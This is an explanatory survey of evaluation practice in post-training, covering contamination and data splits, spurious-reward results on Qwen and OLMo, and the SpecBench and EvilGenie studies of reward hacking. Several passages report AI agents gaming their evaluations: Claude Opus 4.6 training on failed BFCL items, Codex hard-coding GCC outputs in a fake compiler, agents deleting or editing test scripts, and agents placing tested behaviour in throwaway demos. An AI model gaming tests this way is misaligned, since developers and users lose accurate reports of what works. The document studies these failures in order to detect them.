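The first step towards a clean split is to decide what to divide. With preference data, the developer should assign whole prompts, with all their answers, to either training or test, because one prompt usually supplies several comparisons. Four answers to a prompt, for example, give six pairs. If each pair is sent at random to training or test, nine to one, the chance that a test pair has none of its five sibling pairs in training is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The reward model will almost always have been trained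 on the prompt, and usually on both answers. Sometimes the training pairs even suggest the result of the test pair: if A beat B and B beat C in training, A can be expected to beat C, so comparing A and C tests little.

Different prompts can also share a source. Bordt and colleagues found that all the commonly used benchmarks contain near-duplicate questions, or questions whose background text gives away the answer to another, for example because several questions came from the same document. Everything from the same document, user or software project should therefore go on the same side of the split. OpenAI split the InstructGPT prompts by user for this reason.

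The prompts for the reward model, the policy and the final test should also come from three separate sets, because a policy trained on the reward model's prompts can learn the reward model's labelling mistakes. Malik and colleagues add that a benchmark for reward models should share no prompts with the benchmarks for the policies they train. Otherwise the overlap could produce a correlation between the two sets of scores.

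Even a careful split of a single benchmark cannot show whether a gain extends to related tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of 250 murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark, using worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 87%, almost exactly as much as on the training half, but accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning improvement on new questions from the same benchmark but not on related ones.

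The evidence for the second part is weak, because 28% on those puzzles is close to guessing, and a test that a model can barely do may not show an improvement. In a similar experiment with MBPP, a set of beginner programming problems, training on reworded duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, so the skill did carry over in that case. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance.

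### Removing matches

Next, the developer searches the training data for the test questions, such as "A baker sells 12 loaves each morning and 7 each afternoon. How many loaves is that in 5 days?"

| Text in the training data | Exact match | Shared run of eight words |
|---|---|---|
| The same question, word for word | Found | Found |
| "A baker sells 12 loaves each morning and 7 each afternoon. Find the total for 5 days." | Missed | Found |
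| "Before noon a shop sells a dozen loaves, and after noon seven more. What is its total for five days?" | Missed | Missed |

The last version requires the same calculation but shares no two consecutive words with the original. A translation would go undetected for the same reason.

The usual way to find leaked test questions is n-gram matching, which searches for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. K2-Horizon's developers used runs of eight words. Very short questions need a different method, because a few common words will match many unrelated documents. When a short test question appears in the training data, *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation, drops the question and keeps the documents.

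A developer can look for reworded test questions by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, but so do texts that merely share a topic. Spiesberger and colleagues found that even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, on a scale whose maximum is 1, only 60% to 85% were true duplicates, so they used embeddings to make a shortlist and had an LLM judge decide. This method found at least one duplicate in the Olmo 3 training data for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that did exactly this with different variable names.

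They also ran published filters, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team, on the duplicates they had found. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, so the remaining duplicates were harder to detect, and the same filters would catch a larger share in raw text.

Training on reworded test questions can raise scores even on other questions from the same test. In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues put four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries into 10,000 fine-tuning examples, a rate per question based on their findings for MBPP. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than copies trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean copy got worse during training.

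*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on two Nvidia models, describes a filter that shortlists suspicious pairs of training samples and benchmark questions and passes them to an LLM judge. The judge separates copies, paraphrases and leaked answers or methods from harmless similarities in style. The filter removed 20,671 post-training samples, only about 0.09% of the total, but they matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of those checked.

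Smaller projects can publish their counts in full. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared their reinforcement learning prompts with five benchmarks for writing and instruction following.

| Source of training prompts | Prompts | Removed | Benchmark matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct (explicit instructions) | 4,999 | 0 | None |
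| Synthetic decision-support prompts | 3,000 | 0 | None |
| DeepWriting-20K (writing tasks) | 5,000 | 27 | WritingBench (12), Creative Writing v3 (15) |
| Total | 12,999 | 27 | |

They removed a prompt if it matched a test prompt exactly, apart from trivial differences, or if it shared both a run of words and something distinctive, such as a quoted title or a person's name. Requiring something distinctive keeps stock phrases from triggering a removal. A paraphrase that shares no run of words still gets through, so the zeros in the table rule out little more than near-copies.

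### New and private questions

No filter can prove that a question is absent from the training data, and outsiders usually can't search that data. They can only look for indirect signs, such as whether a model completes a question word for word when given the first part. Questions created after the model's training data was collected are safer. People can write them, or a program can generate them, as RandomCalculation does for arithmetic.

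Malik and colleagues drew about 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 from people's conversations with chatbots, mostly unreleased ones, and checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used benchmarks. The 450 safety prompts came from an existing dataset, and the researchers wrote another 102. In most of the benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two answers.

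Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original RewardBench, but the whole drop shouldn't be attributed to contamination. The larger Skywork model fell from 93.8 to 75.8. If it knew the answer to 87.6% of the items and guessed the rest, switching from two options to four would lower its score only to about 91. But Malik and colleagues also set out to write harder questions, and the scores don't show how much of the drop comes from difficulty and how much from losing any advantage the old prompts gave.

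The prompts were unseen when the benchmark came out, but any reward model trained since then may have had them in its training data. A developer who wants a lasting test therefore has to keep some questions private. If a model does much better on the published questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, a leak is a likely reason. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend replacing questions continually, or drawing them at random from a growing pool.

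### How many questions, and how often to use them

A perfectly clean test can still be too small to detect a gain. If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n questions has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Halving the error takes four times as many questions. When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference between their scores. If such questions make up a share d of the test, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). The table applies both formulas to tests mentioned above.

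| Test | Questions | Standard error of one score, at 75% accuracy | Gain equal to two standard errors, if the models differ on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of MuSR | 125 | 3.9 points | 5.7 points |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 160 | 3.4 points | 5.0 points |
| RewardBench 2, staying on topic | 495 | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |
| RewardBench 2, all items | 1,865 | 1.0 points | 1.5 points |
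| RewardBench, four main sections | 2,985 | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |

A difference is usually called real if it is at least two standard errors. When the true gain is exactly that size, the measured gain will still fall below the threshold about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

The half-point rise in the Skywork scores is well below what RewardBench can detect. Even if the old and new models had differed on only 5% of the items, confirming a gain of that size would have taken about 8,000 items. In practice it would take even more, because RewardBench gives its 358 chat items as much total weight as its 1,431 reasoning items, and 984 of the reasoning items are the same 164 programming problems in six languages.

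Repeated use makes a test less reliable even if no question ever enters the training data. If 20 training runs all have a true accuracy of 70% and are scored on 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The best of 20 independent scores will on average be nearly 4 points above the true accuracy, so a developer who picks the best run would report about 74% without having improved anything. In practice the inflation is smaller, because runs scored on the same questions have correlated errors.

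Liu and colleagues met this problem after releasing their models. They kept filtering and extending their preference data until the larger model reached 96.8 on RewardBench, but they held the new versions back, partly because they couldn't tell whether the scores reflected a better reward model or overfitting to the benchmark. In *PostTrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 went further. It looked up the numbers of the BFCL questions its model had failed, then generated training data to fix those failures. The Nemotron developers point out that contamination can also lead developers to keep a worse model, if they use leaked benchmarks to choose between versions during training.

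Few developers manage to save a public benchmark for one final measurement. Those who don't can at least report how many model versions they scored on it, so that readers can judge how much of the best result might be luck.

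## Can random rewards really improve a model?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a widely used model's mathematics score rose by 21 points after training in which a coin flip decided the reward. A higher score after training with a hard-coded reward is therefore not enough to show that the reward taught the model something, though researchers usually assume it is. Other researchers have since attributed the gain to leaked test questions, a badly measured starting score, a side effect of the training algorithm, or skills the model already had. There is evidence for each explanation, but none covers every case.

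### A coin flip in place of an answer key

The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from Alibaba's Qwen family. Shao and colleagues trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular RLVR algorithm that works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, in this case 16.
2. The reward function gives each answer 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
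4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

For example, if 4 of the 16 answers receive a reward, those 4 each have an advantage of 1.7 and the other 12 each have one of −0.6.

Shao and colleagues changed only the reward. The table shows how much 300 training steps with each reward raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%.

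| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the untrained model had favoured | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip contain no information about which answers are right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that replacing the answer key with any other would make no difference to training on such rewards. It doesn't help if most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, because most of the unrewarded answers are then correct too, and GRPO penalises them.

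The odds of the coin flip affected only how fast the model improved. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random produced similar gains in the end. When no answers were rewarded, the model didn't change, because 16 answers with equal rewards all have an advantage of zero.

Most other models did not benefit from random or incorrect rewards, which generally left Llama and OLMo models at the same level or made them worse. Correct rewards still helped several of these models. Shao and colleagues call the random and incorrect rewards "spurious" and warn that many new training methods had shown gains mainly or only on Qwen models.

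### How low was the starting score?

The reported starting score of 49.4% was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and compared their starting scores with those from Qwen's developers and from standardised evaluations. Most had substantially underreported the starting score, and in quite a few the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a proper evaluation.

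Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a note by the chip company's research group about the paper, gives 64.3% as the corrected starting score. From that baseline, it estimates that training with the correct reward raised the score by about 15 points, the incorrect reward by about 10, the random reward by about 5 and the format reward by almost nothing.

One reason for the low score was the chat template, the fixed text and markers that present a question as part of a conversation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that had not been trained to use this template. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, before the random-reward training, the model did much better on MATH-500 without the template. Much of the apparent gain from training only raised the model to the score it could already reach without the template.

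Shao and colleagues got a similar result by changing the prompt. They put a paragraph of "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler, in front of each question, and the untrained model scored 68.8%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, their follow-up post, notes that this is 19.4 points more than with Qwen's default prompt. The filler text raised the score almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. Most of the gain did not come from making answers easier for the grader to read, since the share it could read rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%. Other meaningless prompts did not always help.

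Subtracting a higher baseline is fair only if the trained model would not also have scored higher with a different prompt. Shao and colleagues trained the model with several prompts, and three of them led to similar final scores, though the starting scores ranged from 49.4% to 63.2%. This suggests the corrected gains are roughly right.

### Had the model seen the questions?

A low baseline doesn't explain why the same rewards helped Qwen and harmed Llama. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500, since public code repositories contain the benchmark's problems and solutions. They couldn't search that data, so they gave Qwen the first part of each question and checked whether it could write the rest word for word.

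Given only the opening words of one question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly, which concerns when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question. Mathematical skill would not help a model predict that the missing number was 2²⁴.

The table shows the share of questions that each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. This version of LiveMathBench dates from May 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out.

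| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2% and 1%. The comparison with Llama matters because some endings are easy to guess. Even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 questions exactly when it was shown 80% of each one.

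Shao and colleagues had already found a hint of this. On AIME 2024, the random and incorrect rewards each raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the correct reward. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. They thought the newer questions were less like Qwen's pretraining data. Because each exam has only 30 questions, they also warned against reading much into differences below about 2 points.

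The results on truncated questions show that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but they do not show that random rewards worked by bringing out those memories. To test that explanation, Wu and colleagues needed problems that no model could have memorised.

### Newly generated arithmetic

They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random expressions of 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

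45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which comes to about 8,586.0004. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems.

The model rarely got every decimal place right, so an all-or-nothing reward would have given it almost nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues used partial credit for the correct reward. If a is the model's answer and b is the true value, the reward is essentially

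1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1).

In the example above, an answer of 8,586 earns almost a full point and an answer of 8,588 earns about half a point. They compared this reward with three spurious ones:

- **Random:** a coin flip. Training became unstable and brought no reliable improvement.
- **Inverted:** 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Performance collapsed quickly.
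- **Majority-incorrect:** 1 for matching a wrong answer that had won the model's own majority vote. The model stayed at about its original level or made small, unstable gains, which faded when the problems had ten steps.

Wu and colleagues found that the random and majority-incorrect rewards both clearly raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500. On the clean problems, those gains largely disappeared, but the model still improved steadily with the correct reward and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model.

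Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause. They argued that if Qwen had benefited from random rewards just because it was good at mathematics, it should have benefited on the new problems too. But the two tests differ in content as well as leakage. MATH-500 consists of varied problems stated in words, while RandomCalculation consists of long arithmetic, so a skill that helps with one may be of little use for the other.

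The final score for the correct-reward runs was also their training reward. This score gives partial credit, so a model can raise it by getting closer to the right answers without getting more of them exactly right.

### Looking for the memories inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. During training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the questions and answers together rose. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

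They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and checked whether the untrained model answered correctly. Copying worked well up to layers 18 to 20 but much less well from layer 21. Yan and colleagues concluded that the middle layers trigger recall of an answer and that later layers adapt to it. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this part of the network, they could raise or lower the model's performance on the contaminated benchmarks.

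These experiments locate the changes behind the higher scores, but they are weaker evidence that the changes involve memory. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions it had learned to solve. They also treated Minerva Math as contaminated because scores on it changed so much, although Qwen could complete only 1 of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of each.

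The perplexity results are more persuasive because answer perplexity stayed high on LiveMathBench, where Qwen had nothing to remember. Accuracy there still rose slightly, and it rose on the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to lay out its solutions better or to use skills it already had.

### Why a coin flip has any effect

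Shao and colleagues found a possible mechanism in GRPO by which training with random rewards could bring out leaked answers. The algorithm uses each batch of answers for several updates, and a rule called clipping limits how far any batch can change the model. With the usual setting of 20%, a rewarded answer stops raising a token's probability once that probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and a penalised answer stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times.

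Between those limits, random rewards and penalties cancel out on average. Above the upper limit, only the penalties count, so the average update lowers the token's probability. Below the lower limit, the average update raises it. The upper limit is 2.4% for a token that starts with a probability of 2%, but it would be 102% for one that starts at 85%. The second token can never reach its limit, so it never meets the penalties that would lower its probability on average. Over many updates, the model can therefore come to favour whatever it was already likely to write.

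Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and predicted the program's output, without being able to run it. It got 61% of those answers right and 28% of the others. After the training, it wrote code in almost 96% of its answers. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, explains in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of the training simply helped the model use code more often.

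Shao and colleagues tested this by making models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code can't be the whole explanation. When they gave rewards only for answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen, but the reward for incorrect answers still raised its MATH-500 score by as much as before. The model also repeated itself less, which helped.

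The clipping explanation is compatible with contamination, because a model is likely to write an answer it has memorised. Wu and colleagues point out that tokens in their ten-step arithmetic problems typically had a probability of around 50%. Their probability could therefore reach either clipping limit, 40% or 60%, so random rewards had little lasting effect.

Researchers disagree about how much clipping matters. Shao and colleagues switched it off in three ways and found no improvement on average, although some runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with two algorithms, RLoo and REBEL, that follow the true reward more closely. With random rewards, RLoo and REBEL left Qwen's performance unchanged, while GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another. On a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the one more probable at the start.

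Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject clipping as the direct cause of gains from random rewards. They calculated an upper limit on its contribution and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their experiments, clipping made the model's answers less varied, but less varied answers were not reliably more accurate. They also obtained gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. QwQ comes from the Qwen team, so the Llama result is better evidence that the effect does not depend on Qwen's training data.

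### Gains where nothing had leaked

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, a different team, propose that random rewards help when a model is already capable of the task. They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If n sampled answers include c correct ones, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gets 2 of 16 answers right has an accuracy of 12.5%, but its pass@8 is 77%. Such a model can solve the problem but usually doesn't, so training has something to bring out.

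To separate capability from leakage, the researchers needed tasks that a model was good at but had not memorised. They found two in KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. The table includes one, Operation. The second column gives the share of questions each model could complete exactly from the first 60% of the text.

| Model and task | Completed exactly | Existing capability | Accuracy before training | After random rewards | After correct rewards |
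|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 21.2% | Strong | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 0% | Strong | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Operation | 0% | Strong | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Puzzle | 0% | Weak | 0.8% | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | Weak | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |

Random rewards helped Qwen more on Operation than on the leaked MATH-500, and they also helped Llama on Operation. Leakage explains neither result, but existing capability fits all five rows. Existing capability is not a perfect predictor, since random rewards also raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that it was weak at. Part of the Operation gain may come from how Qwen formats its answers, because rewarding format alone raised its score there by 10 points. The truncated-question test finds only word-for-word memories,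 so it could miss a reworded leak.

To avoid leaked answers, Mao and colleagues used a program to generate new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. They trained saved versions of OLMo 2 7B from different stages of its development. The version from the end of the main pretraining phase scored 2.5% before reinforcement learning. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3.

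A slightly later version had also been trained on 5 billion tokens of mid-training data, a curated mixture with more material aimed at particular tasks. Its accuracy started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by 26.8 points on average. Four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. But the effect was erratic. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

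### The same answers, two different models

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help some models because such rewards do less damage when a model is already accurate. If 14 of 16 answers are right, coin flips reward one wrong answer on average, compared with six if only four are right.

Mao and colleagues tested whether this was enough to explain their results. They collected answers from the earlier and later versions of OLMo 2, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on the same answers and rewards. Each combination had 16 runs of 500 updates.

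| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers. Both versions had the same number of wrongly rewarded answers, so that number can't explain the difference. Something about the later version itself must have made it respond more strongly.

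The evidence for a gain is stronger with answers from the later version than with answers from the earlier one. With answers from the earlier version, the later version's average gain comes almost entirely from the single run that reached 80%. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, no more than the earlier version did. With answers from the later version, the gain is spread across more runs. Without the best run, the average is still nearly 12 points, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version.

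In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. A version of OLMo 2 that started at 20.5% on real problems reached up to 68.5% after training on these prompts with random rewards. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy did not rise above 23% in any of the 32 runs. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

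A model can't learn or recall the answer to a question it never sees, so these gains must come from something more general. Mao and colleagues think training helps a model use abilities it already has. They accept that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of generating answers. Even if the test problems are newly generated, the model may have practiced on similar ones in its mid-training data.

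### How much credit does the reward deserve?

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help, but their results show that a higher score after training doesn't prove the model learned anything from the reward. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that large gains on Qwen models can come from "random rewards that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Contamination is one cause of such gains. Adapting to a prompt template and making more use of existing skills can also produce them, even on questions no model has seen.

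A clean test changed the conclusion about Qwen's mathematics, but it would not have been enough for OLMo 2, whose accuracy on clean problems rose even with random rewards. Researchers can measure how much a reward contributed by training a second copy of the model with random rewards and comparing the two. On MATH-500, the correct reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 points more than a coin-flip reward did. For Qwen2.5-7B on Operation, the difference between the correct and random rewards was 28.8 points.

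Both copies need the same prompts and several runs each, because one run with random rewards can gain more than 60 points while most others barely change. Reporting only the best run would also reintroduce the correct answers, because researchers need them to identify that run.

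## Do hidden tests catch reward hacking?

A hidden test can expose a program that works only on the tests its author could see, but it can't show why the program failed. Two studies of coding agents disagree about how well hidden tests detect reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by how far an agent's score on hidden tests falls below its score on visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) found that hidden tests added little to what an LLM judge could detect by reading the code.

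### Hidden tests that combine features

In each of the 30 SpecBench tasks, an agent must build a complete program from a written specification. The smallest, a JSON parser, takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, an operating system kernel, takes about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine several. In the database task, for example, the agent can see separate tests for joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. A hidden test may do all three in one query. The specification requires the features to work together, and a reference program passes every test.

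Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap (Δ) of 65 points. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the parts did not share enough information. The grouping code, for instance, could not find columns that came from a joined table.

Almost every model scored near-perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores, Δ, tended to be larger on longer tasks. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps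 on average, but Claude Code running Opus 4.6 still had gaps of 43 to 48 points.

Giving agents more steps did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues append to the paper, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. They could see how fast each program ran by itself, but the hidden test measured how fast a whole model trained with it. Between the 10th and 100th steps, the gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26 to 58 percentage points. This resembles the curves for learned rewards, where the proxy keeps rising after the true reward has stopped rising.

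### What a gap can mean

A program with ordinary faults has a positive Δ even when the agent hasn't gamed the tests, although Zhao and colleagues write that a positive Δ "reflects the agent gaming the proxy". Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, and faults in different features are independent. Tests of one feature then pass 95% of the time, while tests that combine four features pass 0.95⁴ of the time, or 81%. Δ is then 14 points without any cheating, and it rises to 29 points for tests that combine eight features. Longer programs have more features that can interfere with each other, so ordinary faults alone could make Δ grow with length.

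The researchers' inspection of the programs supports this reading. Deliberate exploits were rare, and far more failures came from features that did not work together or from missed edge cases. The researchers describe the database with the 65-point gap as an example of such failures, not of deliberate reward hacking. Stronger models also have smaller gaps, which makes sense if Δ mostly reflects skill.

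Another experiment helps to separate lack of ability from lack of incentive by showing agents tests of feature combinations. If an agent can combine the features but had no incentive to, seeing these tests should close the gap, Δ. On the database task, Δ fell from 35 points to 9, a change equivalent to about three of that task's 11 hidden tests. On the C compiler task, Δ rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. The agents on those tasks probably found the combinations too difficult, since they now had an incentive to get them right.

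The compiler task also produced a clear case of cheating. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the stored result for each program, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose between versions by their visible test scores, so it kept the lookup table.

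A gap of zero can also be a bad sign. Some agents on this task produced compilers that did not work at all, and these had no gap because they failed both sets of tests. Δ is therefore informative only alongside the hidden score.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler from outside SpecBench, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones. Nearly all its failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Its developers had relied on the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 valid programs, so their tests never required it to reject a program. Because the failures reflect this gap in the tests, the term "reward hacking" fits the result only loosely.

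The 14.5-point gap for this compiler is probably also too small. The researchers took half of the hidden tests (150) from the torture suite. Those tests were contaminated for this compiler, which already passed the whole suite. Without them, its hidden pass rate would be about 66% and the gap about 31 points.

Δ is best understood as the amount by which the visible score overstates how well a program works. A developer deciding whether to use the program needs to know this amount, whatever its cause, but Δ can't measure how often a model cheats.

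### Hidden tests from the same pool

Gabor and colleagues published EvilGenie in November 2025 and revised it in May 2026. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agent worked in a folder that contained the problem, the visible tests with their expected answers, and the script that ran them. It could copy the answers into its program, read them from the file, or edit the script.

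Nine of the problems had faulty tests, some of which rejected valid answers. The table covers the other 145, which three agents attempted: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A heuristic is a program that uses a real method but doesn't solve the general problem. For example, it might search every possibility when the input is small and print 0 when it is large, because 0 is usually right.

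| Final verdict | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests, failed a hidden one | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Clear reward hack | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Solved the problem, then deleted the test script | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Nine programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and only two were clear hacks. Four were honest attempts that each failed just one hidden test, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an edge case. Hidden tests also missed half of the heuristics that passed the visible tests, because few of the tests for that problem covered the cases the heuristic got wrong.

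The other three clear hacks could not have shown up as a difference between the two scores. In two of them, Claude stored the answers to some of the visible tests but still failed others. In the third, Gemini edited the test script but submitted a correct solution.

LLM judges read the problem and the final program. On these 145 problems, GPT-5 caught every known hack and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, which had an adjustable setting. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests improve on them very little.

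The evidence for this ranking is thin. The comparison of judges used the 308 programs from Codex and Claude Code, and by the researchers' count only 12 of them were reward hacks. Most of those came from the nine faulty problems, where what counts as cheating is debatable. The perfect record on the other problems is based on only four hacks. A judge that catches only 60% of hacks would catch all four about one time in eight. People reviewed only 27 programs, nearly all of which a judge or another automatic check had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would count as honest.

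### Why the results differ

The two studies hid different kinds of tests. EvilGenie's hidden tests are a random sample from the same pool as the visible ones. If a program gives wrong answers on a share q of that pool, its chance of passing ten hidden tests is about

(1 − q)¹⁰.

A program that has only memorised the visible answers gets almost everything else wrong, so it will almost certainly fail the hidden tests. A heuristic that fails on 5% of the pool passes all ten hidden tests 60% of the time, as does a genuine solution with bugs that affect 5% of the pool. Unless a program has memorised the answers, passing many visible tests already suggests that it fails on only a small share of the pool. Hidden tests from the same pool are therefore good at catching memorised answers but not much else.

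SpecBench's hidden tests differ systematically from the visible ones, so they catch programs whose parts work only in isolation as well as memorised answers. But many more failures that involve no reward hacking also end up in the gap between visible and hidden test scores. Khalifa and colleagues warn, in describing their HumanEval experiment, that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. They therefore showed their judge both sets of tests along with the code.

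Hidden tests can also pass a program that implements the required behaviour outside the component it was meant to be in. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents asked to write a software library. When they could check their work against the tests, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. Rerunning the tests with the library disabled reveals this, because the demo still passes.

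### Tasks with no honest solution

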